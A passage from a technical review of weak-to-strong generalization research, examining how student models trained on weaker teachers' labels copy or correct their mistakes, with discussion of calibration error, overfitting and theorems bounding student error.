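| SciQ (science questions) | 64.2% | 76.4% | 80.8% | 83.7% |
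| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 59.8% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.8% | 51.2% | 52.5% | 51.9% |

Larger models do clearly better on most of these tests, so a larger Pythia teacher is more capable. But Pythia-70M scores barely above chance (50%) on WinoGrande and only about 60% on PIQA, where chance is also 50%. Such a model is unlikely to be able to judge what makes a reply harmful, yet after 125 training steps it picks the preferred reply more than nine times out of ten. This is most likely because the two replies differ in something easy to detect, such as typical phrases of refusal. If so, the dataset tests how students learn a fairly simple cue from a teacher that already detects it well. The reward-modelling data of Burns and colleagues, on which students recovered very little of the gap, must have been much harder.

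High accuracy also leaves little room for differences between students, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both answer the same questions, and only questions that just one model gets right affect the difference. If there were 160 such questions (4% of the total) and the models were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 questions, or 0.3 points. A student would need to lead by about 25 questions, or 0.6 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

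This calculation covers only the choice of test questions. Fine-tuning the same model again would also give a slightly different result, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the new scoring layer are usually random. Repeated runs would measure this variation, but Yao and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. The variation also affects several results at once, because a teacher that happened to turn out well would benefit every student that learned from it.

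The result for accuracy is still credible. The largest student in each family has three smaller teachers, and chance would put its three results in the expected order one time in six, and do so in both families one time in 36. Together with the results on Quartz and those of Burns and colleagues, this leaves little doubt that better teachers produce more accurate students, at least when the teacher and student come from the same family.

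### Which calibration error is it?

Yao and colleagues do not say which version of ECE they plot or how many bins they use. The version matters because their notation always lists the preferred reply first.

Suppose one computes the error on the probability of the first reply. The first reply is then the right answer in every example, so its true frequency is 1 at every level of confidence. The calibration error becomes

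average of (1 − probability of the preferred reply)

This number does not measure calibration. A model that always has confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. It gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, so the formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A model scores zero only if it gives every preferred reply a probability of 1.

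The published figures rule this version out. When GPT-2 Base is wrong, it gives the preferred reply a probability of at most 0.5, so each wrong answer adds at least 0.5 to the sum. It is wrong on 9.05% of the test examples, so its wrong answers alone bring the average to at least 0.045, but the reported ECE is 0.042. For Pythia-70M, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.038, which is below the reported 0.049. But to get 0.049, the model would have to be almost undecided on every question it got wrong and give an average probability of nearly 0.99 to the answers it got right, which is implausible.

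The plotted quantity must therefore be either the ECE on the top answer, as Guo and colleagues define it, or the ECE on the first reply after shuffling the order of the replies. For these models the two are equivalent apart from sampling noise. Swapping the replies turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.2. With a random order, then, a first reply that the model gives a probability of 0.8 is the preferred one 80% of the time exactly when the model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8.

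The order of the replies also determines how the plotted ECE relates to MCE, the measure in the theorems. If the replies are shuffled, MCE is twice the ECE, as Yao and colleagues write. If the preferred reply always comes first, as in their notation, the MCE of GPT-2 Base would be at least 0.09, more than twice its plotted ECE of 0.042. The experiments are therefore relevant to the calibration theorem only if we read it as applying to shuffled pairs.

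The reported ECE values also bound the models' average confidence, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE. Pythia-70M's accuracy is 92.45%, so its average confidence is between 87.5% and 97.4%. For GPT-2 Base the range is 86.7% to 95.2%. Each range includes values above and below the model's accuracy, so either model could be overconfident or underconfident.

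### Larger students and the U shape

Students with more parameters tended to have a higher ECE, meaning they were worse calibrated. Pythia-70M was the least accurate Pythia model and also had the lowest ECE. Guo and colleagues had observed the same tendency in neural networks.

The training setup in this experiment may be one reason. Yao and colleagues give the same learning rate and number of steps for all model sizes. Larger models often fit their training data faster, so after 125 steps a large student may be at a later stage of training than a small one. Confidence changes during training, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from this difference in stage. One could separate the two effects by comparing students at the point where they fit the weak labels equally well.

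The U shape appears when the student stays the same and the teacher grows. The student's ECE falls and then rises, so it is lowest with a medium-sized teacher. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the teacher's calibration and the teacher-student disagreement. A small teacher is well calibrated, but its predictions differ a lot from the student's. As the teacher grows, their predictions get closer, but the teacher becomes less well calibrated and the student picks up some of that error.

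Some invented figures show how this could produce a U. Suppose three teachers, from smallest to largest, have calibration errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09, and their disagreement with the student adds 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. The sums are 0.11, 0.09 and 0.11, lowest for the middle teacher. However, the theorem that Yao and colleagues cite only sets wide upper and lower limits on the student's calibration error, so the error could follow a U, rise steadily or fall steadily as teachers get larger.

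The explanation also depends on teacher and student disagreeing less as the teacher grows. This is plausible because a larger teacher is closer in size to its student, but the curves show only accuracy and ECE. Computing the disagreement for each pair from the same predictions would be easy and would test the explanation directly.

The U may also be due to chance. A U needs at least three points, and only the largest model in each family has three smaller teachers. Unless some models also taught copies of themselves, the evidence for a U therefore comes from two students, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 XL, with three teachers each. If the three values differed only by chance, the middle value would be the lowest with probability 1/3, and this would happen in both families with probability 1/9. That is four times as likely as the corresponding coincidence for accuracy.

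The depth of the dip also matters, because the upward bias of ECE in small samples depends on how well calibrated a model is. The bias is a minor concern at the two published values. If the true difference between confidence and accuracy in a bin is 0.05, chance makes it look smaller about as often as larger, so the average is nearly right. If the true difference is close to zero, chance can only make it look larger, so the bias is largest for the best-calibrated models. This makes differences in calibration look smaller than they are, which could flatten a real U but would not create one.

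Sampling error is more of a problem. With 4,000 examples, an ECE of about 0.05 has a standard error of roughly 0.004, so two values would have to differ by about 0.01, or about a fifth of Pythia-70M's ECE, before the difference meant much. Both sides of the U would have to be higher than the middle by that amount, and even then the dip could be due to one lucky training run that produced a well-calibrated teacher.

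With only four model sizes, a peak in a curve can be misleading. In the benchmark results of Biderman and colleagues, Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B all scored exactly 36.5% on WSC, another test of what pronouns refer to, while Pythia-410M scored 62.5%, so a plot of the scores has a sharp peak at a medium size. Identical scores far below 50% probably mean that the three models gave the same answer to almost every question, and that Pythia-410M happened to give the other answer more often. The peak would then have little to do with how well the models work out what pronouns refer to. Nothing suggests that the same thing happened on CAI-Harmless, but a bend in a curve with so few points needs confirmation from other datasets and repeated runs.

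### Training for longer

The main experiments stop after one pass over the weak labels. Yao and colleagues increased the number of passes to find out what happens when the student follows its teacher more closely. Pythia-70M was the teacher for the three larger Pythia models, and GPT-2 Base was the teacher for the three larger GPT-2 models. As training went on, the students' accuracy and ECE both fell towards the teacher's.

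A perfect copy of the teacher would have the same accuracy and ECE. The teacher, Pythia-70M, has the lowest accuracy and the lowest ECE in its family, so a student that grows more like it should become less accurate but better calibrated, even though the training objective includes neither measure.

Calibration can improve in two ways, with different consequences for anyone who relies on the student. In the invented figures below, both the teacher and the student are underconfident.

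| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Student after one pass | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
| Student after many passes | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

The student's confidence is initially lower than its accuracy, but the gap shrinks by three points with more training. One point comes from higher confidence and the other two from lower accuracy. Users get almost no benefit from a gap that shrinks because the student answers more questions wrong.

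If the models are overconfident, the student has to change its confidence instead. Suppose the teacher is right on 92% of questions with an average confidence of 96%, and the student starts at 94% and 99%. After many passes, the student is right on 92.5% with an average confidence of 96.5%. The gap between its confidence and accuracy has shrunk from five points to four because confidence fell more than accuracy, so its stated confidence has become more trustworthy. The published curves fit both accounts, and we would need the students' average confidence to tell which is correct.

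The gain in calibration from longer training depends on the choice of teacher. If the teacher were worse calibrated than the student, copying it more closely should raise the student's ECE. Yao and colleagues didn't test this case, because they ran the longer training only with the smallest model of each family as the teacher. It would be a stronger test of their explanation, because ECE should rise with longer training if they are right, but fall if longer training generally reduces ECE.

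The fall in accuracy and ECE has better support than the U shape because it appears in both families and for students of several sizes. If the direction of each change were random, all six students would lose accuracy only one time in 64. The real probability is higher, because the three students in each family share one teacher, one set of weak labels and one test set, and errors in those labels would push all three in the same direction. The experiment is closer to two independent trials than to six, and both used the same dataset.

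After long enough training, GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell below the 90.95% of its teacher, GPT-2 Base. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's expressive power, which lets it overfit to the weak labels. They note that their theorems do not guarantee that a student will beat its teacher.

Copying alone cannot explain this result. A perfect copy of GPT-2 Base would get 3,638 test questions right, so GPT-2 XL can only get fewer right by missing questions that its teacher answers correctly. Memorisation is a possible cause. If the teacher is wrong about as often on the training examples as on the test examples, roughly 360 of the 4,000 weak labels are wrong. On the first pass, the student mostly learns what the labels have in common. With each further pass, a model of this size can memorise more of the individual labels, including the wrong ones, which may lead to mistakes on new questions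 that the teacher answers correctly.

In that case, more training would bring the student closer to its teacher on the training examples but not necessarily on new ones. Yao and colleagues describe extra passes as a way to reduce the teacher-student disagreement, and their theorems concern the average disagreement over all possible examples. Measuring the disagreement on both the training and test sets would show whether GPT-2 XL was still becoming more like GPT-2 Base when its performance fell below the teacher's.

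They do not report the size of the drop. By the earlier calculation, a student would have to answer about 25 fewer questions correctly than its teacher, at roughly 90.3%, before we could be confident that it was worse. With a smaller shortfall, the student might only have become as inaccurate as its teacher, losing everything it had gained in the first pass.

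## When does a student copy its teacher's mistakes, and when does it correct them?

Training on weak labels rewards a student for matching its teacher, but a student that matched its teacher on every question would have a PGR of zero. To do better, it has to answer some new questions differently, and most of those differences have to be improvements. Experiments and theory largely agree that a student copies the mistakes that its pretrained representation (the internal description of an input that it learned to compute during pretraining) makes easy to fit, and corrects those that the representation makes hard to fit.

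### Agreement with the teacher

The simplest measure of copying is agreement, the share of test questions on which student and teacher give the same answer. The figures below are invented, and describe a two-class task with 1,000 questions, of which the teacher gets 700 right and 300 wrong.

| Student | Teacher's right answers kept | Teacher's mistakes copied | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
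| Smaller | 665 of 700 | 180 of 300 | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Larger | 665 of 700 | 135 of 300 | 83.0% | 80.0% |

A student is more accurate than its teacher if it corrects more of the teacher's mistakes than it adds new ones. The smaller student corrects 120 and adds 35. A student agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right (70% of the time here) if it copies more mistakes than it adds. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the student could not agree with the teacher more often than the teacher is right, and the smaller student would agree about 61% of the time.

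Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and teacher was high, and often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes. They concluded that students imitate some of their teachers' errors. Some of the shared errors may instead occur because some questions are hard or ambiguous for any model. A ceiling model, which never sees the weak labels, would also get some of these questions wrong, so its agreement with the teacher would be a useful baseline.

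Larger students agreed less with their teachers, especially on questions that the teacher got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels. On a two-class task, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is right, so the finding partly restates that larger students are more accurate. It also shows that they become more accurate by correcting the teacher's mistakes. In chess, a move can differ from the teacher's and still be wrong. Agreement also fell there as students got larger, although accuracy stayed flat under the smallest teachers. If agreement fell under those teachers too, the larger students were replacing some of the teacher's moves with moves that were no better.

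### Accuracy during training

How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes changes during training. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained students with a single pass over the weak labels. The student's accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout when teacher and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the pass. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have learned something general about how its teacher goes wrong rather than memorised individual labels.

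Stopping training when accuracy on true labels was highest would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, where training lasted two passes, it would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with choosing when to stop using held-out weak labels. These gains measure the damage from overfitting, but achieving them requires true labels. They are also slightly too large, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

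### Mistakes that are easy or hard to fit

Burns and colleagues also tested how the pattern of mistakes affects the student. They trained linear classifiers on one mid-sized model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The teachers could use only the first part of each activation vector, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any teacher exactly, and it hardly improved on them. Its agreement with the teacher was well above the teacher's accuracy.

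A second version of the experiment replaced these labels with true labels, some of them flipped at random to give the same accuracy. The student did much better than its labels, because random mistakes do not depend on the question. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the right answer is still the most common label for every type of question, and a student with enough data will learn it. A third version added random mistakes to the labels of one of the linear teachers. The student's accuracy came close to that teacher's without the added mistakes, so the student had corrected the random mistakes and copied the systematic ones.

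The same holds for a wider range of patterns. For each language dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy as a real teacher's. They flipped labels either at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those it got right with the most confidence. PGR differed widely between these sets, so a teacher's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how well its student will do. Students trained on a real teacher's labels often improved for a while and then overfitted. They overfitted much faster when the mistakes were on the longest prompts, and often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random.

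In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt saying whether the teacher judged the answer correct, so the student only had to repeat that judgment. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

### Correction through similar examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why some of a teacher's mistakes are hard for a student to fit. Suppose ten versions of a negative film review differ only in wording. The teacher labels eight of them "negative" and two "positive", perhaps because those two contain the word "incredible". A student that recognises the ten as equivalent will give them all the same answer. Training favours "negative", which is right for all ten, because it contradicts only two of the teacher's labels, while "positive" contradicts eight. Lang and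 colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

If five more versions have no label because the teacher's confidence was too low, the student will answer "negative" for these as well. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion. It matters only when the teacher leaves some examples unlabelled or a researcher discards its less confident labels.

The same consistency that removes a teacher's scattered mistakes can also spread mistakes that are concentrated. If the teacher had mislabelled six of the ten reviews, the best fit would be to label them all "positive", and the student would be wrong on all ten.

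The theorem depends on how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. Lang and colleagues measure this by an expansion factor c. Take the correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, and suppose they are a share p of all correctly labelled ones. Their neighbours, such as paraphrases, must then include more than c × p of the wrongly labelled examples. For a student that gives neighbours the same answer, and that does not contradict too many labels, the guarantee is

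true error ≤ share of labels contradicted + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half. With α = 0.2, c = 0.8 and a student that contradicts 20% of the labels, its true error is at most 16%. Without any assumption about neighbours, one could guarantee only 40%. An extra term covers examples on which the student is inconsistent, and a further version of the theorem requires only that most examples get the same answer as most of their neighbours.

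Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student is a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. The table gives the student's worst result from five training runs.

| True class | Expansion factor | Teacher's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
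|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the teacher was wrong more often and the expansion factor was lower. On reviews without a label, it did much better than guessing in both classes. A word-counting student could have fitted this teacher perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", but it would then have copied every mistake and learned nothing about the unlabelled reviews. The evidence covers one dataset and a two-word rule, and Lang and colleagues could only estimate the expansion factor because calculating it exactly would take too much computation.

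*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and traces the connections to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can use. For example, if a film review contains the word "incredible" as well as subtler praise, the teacher correctly labels it positive because of that word. From many such reviews, the student can learn that the subtler praise is also positive, and use it to label reviews where the word is missing or misleading.

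### Mistakes that the student cannot generalise

In Lang and colleagues' theory, a student corrects its teacher's mistake by contradicting the teacher's wrong label during training. Xue and colleagues object that large networks can fit every label, even the wrong ones, and still do better than their teacher on new examples. This is called benign overfitting, and they give an example where one can calculate it exactly.

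The task is to predict a number y, which varies around zero with a variance of 1. The teacher's only useful feature mixes y with unrelated noise z, also of variance 1, and its best prediction turns out to be

0.6y + 0.49z

The weak teacher labels each example 0.6y + 0.49z, where y is the true value. Its error is −0.4y + 0.49z, so its mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has one feature equal to y and a very large number of random noise features. It learns the general rule 0.6y from the weak labels, because z is unrelated to y. It uses the noise features to fit the remaining 0.49z on the training examples, so it matches the weak labels there almost perfectly. On a new example the noise features take new values, so what the student memorised has almost no effect. Its error is then close to −0.4y, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.16.

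The student thus copies the teacher's tendency to predict values too close to zero, because it can express that tendency through its feature for y, but it does not carry the noise over to new examples, because none of its main features can express it. Xue and colleagues prove more generally that, in a broad class of models with fixed features, the student copies whichever of its teacher's mistakes its own main features can express. Their score for comparing teachers, described earlier, comes from this result.

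*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) offers a simpler reason for some of the gain. It analyses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise, in a case where the student has no features that the teacher lacks. If the teacher's penalty was too small, the teacher has fitted some of the noise in its true labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth this out. If the teacher's penalty was at or above the optimum, the student can never do better than the teacher. A control experiment with a student of the teacher's own size would show how much of the gain in language models comes from such smoothing.

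### What pretraining contributes

Language models change their features during fine-tuning, so theories with fixed features can explain only part of the effect. Burns and colleagues looked for such changes on a subset of their language tasks. They first trained a linear classifier on the pretrained model's final activations, using true labels, and it reached an average accuracy of 72%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new linear classifier on its activations, again using true labels. This classifier reached 78%, clearly above the accuracy of the student's own answers. Training on weak labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though its output still repeated some of the teacher's mistakes.

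This fits the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge from pretraining. In another model, by Moniri and Hassani, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the teacher and keeps what it learned about the hard part in pretraining. Their proof covers a single training step and assumes that the student already knows the hard part.

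Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse many steps and assume less prior knowledge. Their inputs have d dimensions, and the right answer depends on a single direction. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller space of s dimensions, and the student uses a transformed version of the teacher's output to find the direction within it. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^1.5 and does not depend on d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, it needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The student also keeps what it knew about other tasks. However, the proof only guarantees that the student's error on the target direction falls to about the teacher's error. It explains how a modest number of imperfect labels can draw out a skill, but not why the student would surpass its teacher at that skill.

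Yao, Wang and colleagues connect pretraining to the rise and fall of accuracy during fine-tuning. In their theory, pretraining determines the student's starting direction, and the student can learn from weak labels if that direction is close enough to the true one. The proof covers only angles up to a limit of between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, depending on the type of network, but in simulations students could learn from up to about 50 degrees away. Students whose starting direction had a correlation of 0.1 with the true one never beat their teacher, while those with a correlation of at least 0.7 soon beat it, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards its level. A student in this model can bring its training loss to zero by reproducing its teacher exactly, so it is more accurate than the teacher only before it reaches that point.

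Some simple arithmetic shows why the way there can lead through a better point. Suppose the student starts with a squared error of A, the teacher's is B, and the two errors are unrelated. After the student has moved a fraction t of the way towards the teacher, its error is

(1 − t)²A + t²B

which is lowest at t = A/(A + B).

| Case | Start (A) | Teacher (B) | Best point | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
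| Equally good | 1 | 1 | half of the way | 0.5 |
| Good start, poor teacher | 0.25 | 1 | a fifth of the way | 0.2 |
| Poor start, good teacher | 1 | 0.25 | four fifths of the way | 0.2 |

The better the student's starting point and the worse its teacher, the sooner it should stop training. This matches the reward-modelling results, in which accuracy peaked early when the gap was large and kept rising when it was small. A student with a good start and a poor teacher also ends up worse than it began if it doesn't stop early. Something similar seems to have happened in chess, where Burns and colleagues found that some students of much weaker teachers played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. These models had seen games by fairly strong players during pretraining. Fine-tuning a language model is far more complicated than moving along a straight line, but the calculation shows that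 accuracy can peak and fall without memorisation.

### The Bayesian objection

An ideal Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. A sufficiently capable student should be able to consider both "give the right answer" and "answer as the teacher would". Since the labels come from the teacher, the second hypothesis predicts them better, and with enough data an ideal learner must come to favor it. On this view, a stronger student should imitate its teacher better, and weak-to-strong generalization looks like a failure to learn.

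EleutherAI accepts that the labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's heuristics than for the truth. Its answer is that the student's prior favours the truth. One can work out how strong that prior would have to be. Suppose the teacher gets 10% of the labels wrong. A student that aims for the right answer and allows for 10% noise gives a probability of 0.9 to each correct label and 0.1 to each wrong one, whereas perfect imitation predicts every label with certainty. The average advantage of imitation per label is

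0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

After 4,000 labels this adds up to about 1,900 bits, so the truth remains more probable only if the prior favoured it by a factor of more than 2^1,900.

That may be realistic, even though it sounds absurd. A common way to set a prior is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every bit needed to describe it. The 1,900 bits are less than 250 bytes, and a complete description of when a particular neural network goes wrong could easily be longer. A student without a short description of its teacher's mistakes would need many more labels before it learned to imitate them. This also explains the experiments with artificial labels. "Wrong on the longest prompts" is a very short description, and students learned it quickly. If the prompt includes the teacher's answer, imitation takes almost no description. Random mistakes have no description shorter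 than a list of them, so learning them never helps with new questions.

Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and the figures are only an illustration. Still, the objection appears to be right about unlimited data, where Burns and colleagues also expect the student to imitate its teacher perfectly. The gains researchers measure depend on the data being limited. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats the problem as the transfer of a concept the student already has, and proves a related result, that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits even then.

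### Larger students and the overfitting of GPT-2 XL

The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes is compatible with GPT-2 XL, the largest student in its family, eventually becoming less accurate than its teacher. The finding compares models of different sizes, whereas the GPT-2 XL result follows one model over many training passes. A large student can copy fewer mistakes than a small one at every stage and still copy more as training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its theory and experiments that strong models should avoid excessive training.

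This explains why the student's accuracy falls, but copying alone cannot make it fall below the teacher's. Several differences from the experiments of Burns and colleagues could explain the further drop.

Long training alone is probably not enough to make a student copy its teacher's mistakes. The chess students made five passes over their labels without early stopping, and larger students still agreed less with their teachers than smaller ones did. The amount of data may matter more. The chess students had 50,000 weak labels, while GPT-2 XL had 4,000, which are much easier to memorise. Memorisation was harmless in Xue and colleagues' example because the features that stored it were almost unrelated across inputs. But real prompts and replies share words and phrases, so a memorised mistake can affect the answers to similar questions.

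GPT-2 XL also has little margin for new errors because its teacher is already accurate. Suppose a student corrects 40% of its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is right on 60% of questions, the student can get up to 27% of that 60% wrong before its accuracy falls to the teacher's. If the teacher is right on 91%, like GPT-2 Base, the limit is 4%, so a little harmful memorisation is enough to push the student below its teacher.

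Scale may matter mainly through pretraining. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as its teacher, and so far more room to memorise, but it was pretrained on the same text. The largest GPT-4-family models had far more pretraining compute, and Yao, Wang and colleagues found that parameters alone do not let a student beat its teacher. Training GPT-2 XL for the same number of steps on new weak labels, instead of repeating the same 4,000, would separate memorisation from ordinary imitation. If memorisation is why the student falls below its teacher, its accuracy should then settle near the teacher's.

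## What can be proved about the student from its teacher?

GPT-2 XL eventually became less accurate than the teacher it was copying, and no theorem rules that out. Existing theorems relate a student's error and calibration to its teacher's through the distance between their predictions, but the one about calibration is false as stated. Some theorems only limit how much better or worse than its teacher the student can be. Others guarantee that the student improves on its teacher, but they require stronger assumptions.

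In most of these theorems, a model's error is the KL divergence from the truth to its prediction, not its share of wrong answers. If a question has one right answer and the model gives it probability q, the error is −ln q, which is 0.22 for q = 0.8 and 0.69 for q = 0.5.

### How far the student's error can move

Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues limits the change in error:

|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C × √D

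D is the teacher-student disagreement. The constant C is (√2/γ) × ln(1/γ), where γ is the smallest probability that either model ever gives to any class.

A short proof starts from an identity in a companion paper by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. When every question has one right answer, it reads

teacher's error − student's error = average of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

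where both probabilities are those of the right answer. The rest takes three steps.

1. Above γ, the slope of the logarithm is at most 1/γ. The two logarithms therefore differ by at most the difference between the probabilities, divided by γ.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the difference between the probabilities on each question to √(KL/2).
3. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the average difference is at most √(D/2).

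The change in error is therefore at most √(D/2)/γ, which has the same form as Theorem 1 but a smaller constant. In their appendix proof, Yao and colleagues use a more general inequality that compares the average of one function under the teacher's and the student's predictions. They apply it to two different functions, one built from each model's probabilities, which the inequality does not allow. The theorem still holds because the short proof does not need that step.

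Both constants grow quickly as γ shrinks.

| Smallest probability γ | C in Theorem 1 | Constant from the short proof | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 651 | 71 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 9,769 | 707 | 6.9 |

If γ is 0.01 and D is 0.01, even the smaller constant allows the error to change by 7.1, but no error can exceed 4.6. For confident models, the theorem is therefore informative only when the disagreement is very small. Some dependence on γ is unavoidable because the KL divergence gives little weight to classes to which the teacher assigns low probability, and one of those may be the right answer. For example, if the teacher assigns the right answer a probability of 0.001 and the student assigns it 0.02, the divergence is only 0.016, but the student's error is lower by 3.0.

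Yao and colleagues conclude from the lower limit that weak-to-strong training hinders the student's improvement. The student can improve on its teacher only if the two disagree, and training minimises their disagreement. But the theorem requires very little disagreement for a useful gain. With γ = 0.1, the short proof allows the error to fall by 0.1 once the disagreement D reaches 0.0002.

They also conclude that a better teacher should produce a better student, since the limits on the student's error move with the teacher's error. The experiments support this, but the theorem does not imply it. Suppose two teachers have errors of 0.5 and 0.4, and the theorem allows each student's error to differ from its teacher's by up to 0.3. The first student's error can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second's from 0.1 to 0.7, so the worse teacher may have the better student.

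### A guaranteed gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student will improve under certain conditions. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and measure error by the average squared difference. The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and chooses a function on top of it from some class, such as all weighted sums of its features. The theorem needs three conditions:

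- The class is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it.
- The class contains the true function.
- Training finds the function in the class that is closest to the teacher, on average over all possible inputs.

Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between student and teacher. The student improves by at least as much as it still disagrees with its teacher after training.

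Suppose two equally likely inputs are paraphrases of each other and the student's representation does not distinguish them, so it must predict the same number for both. The right answer is 2 for each, and the teacher predicts 2 and 4. If we plot each pair of numbers as a point, the truth is (2, 2), the teacher is (2, 4), and the student can be anywhere on the diagonal line where both numbers are equal. The closest point to the teacher on that line is (3, 3).

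- The teacher's error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.
- The student's error is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- The misfit is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The teacher, the student and the truth form a right triangle with the right angle at the student. By Pythagoras's theorem, the teacher's squared error (2) equals the student's squared error (1) plus the squared distance between student and teacher (1). The student has removed the part of the teacher's error that the student's model class cannot express.

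The general proof follows the same picture. Let the student be the point in a convex set that is closest to the teacher, and let the truth be another point in the set. Because the set is convex, it contains the straight line from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between the directions to the teacher and to the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step along this line would lead to a point closer to the teacher, but the student is already the closest point in the set. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

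If the student can use every weighted sum of its features, the set is flat, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. This explains why Charikar and colleagues found the two almost equal in simulations with linear functions. If the set has a boundary, the gain can exceed the misfit. For example, if the student in the example could not predict more than 2.5, it would end up at (2.5, 2.5), with an error of 0.25, a misfit of 1.25 and a gain of 1.75.

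The misfit in the theorem is the student's disagreement with the teacher over all inputs, not only the training examples. In the benign-overfitting example of Xue and colleagues, the student had almost no misfit on its training labels, but its misfit on new inputs was 0.24, equal to the teacher's error (0.40) minus the student's (0.16).

### When the conditions fail

In practice, the student's class rarely contains the exact truth, and the number of weak labels is limited. Charikar and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by adding error terms, one of which grows with √ε, where ε is the error of the strong ceiling. The others shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes 16 times as much data. Ignoring constants, a ceiling error of 0.01 adds a term of about 0.1, which could easily be larger than the misfit.

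The effect appears in their molecular data, where they used eight small teachers to train a larger model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. With all eight, the student's error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit by between 0.04 and 0.17, so the simple inequality failed. The teacher's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing a teacher, since the teacher with the lowest value produced the most accurate student. However, calculating that value requires some true labels to measure the teacher's error.

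Whether the student's function class contains the truth also determines whether the student does better or worse than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their simulations, so that a model with a good representation taught one with a poor one, the misfit between student and teacher matched how much worse the student did than its teacher. The same happened without the swap when both models had too little pretraining data, because the larger model then learned the worse representation. A large misfit alone could therefore mean either a large improvement or a large deterioration.

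### The same guarantee for KL divergence

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to every Bregman divergence. A Bregman divergence takes a convex function and measures how far it lies above its tangent at another point. The function x² gives the squared difference, and the negative entropy gives the KL divergence. A version of Pythagoras's theorem holds for all of them, and for KL divergence it gives

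KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ teacher) − KL(student ‖ teacher)

The conditions are the same as before, except that the student must minimise the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(teacher ‖ student). Yao and colleagues prove the same result for classifiers in the companion paper.

The two paraphrases again show that the direction matters. Suppose "yes" is right with probability 0.8 for both, and the teacher gives it 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The teacher's average error is then 0.119. The student again has to give both the same probability.

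| Training minimises | Student's probability | Student's error | Teacher's error − misfit |
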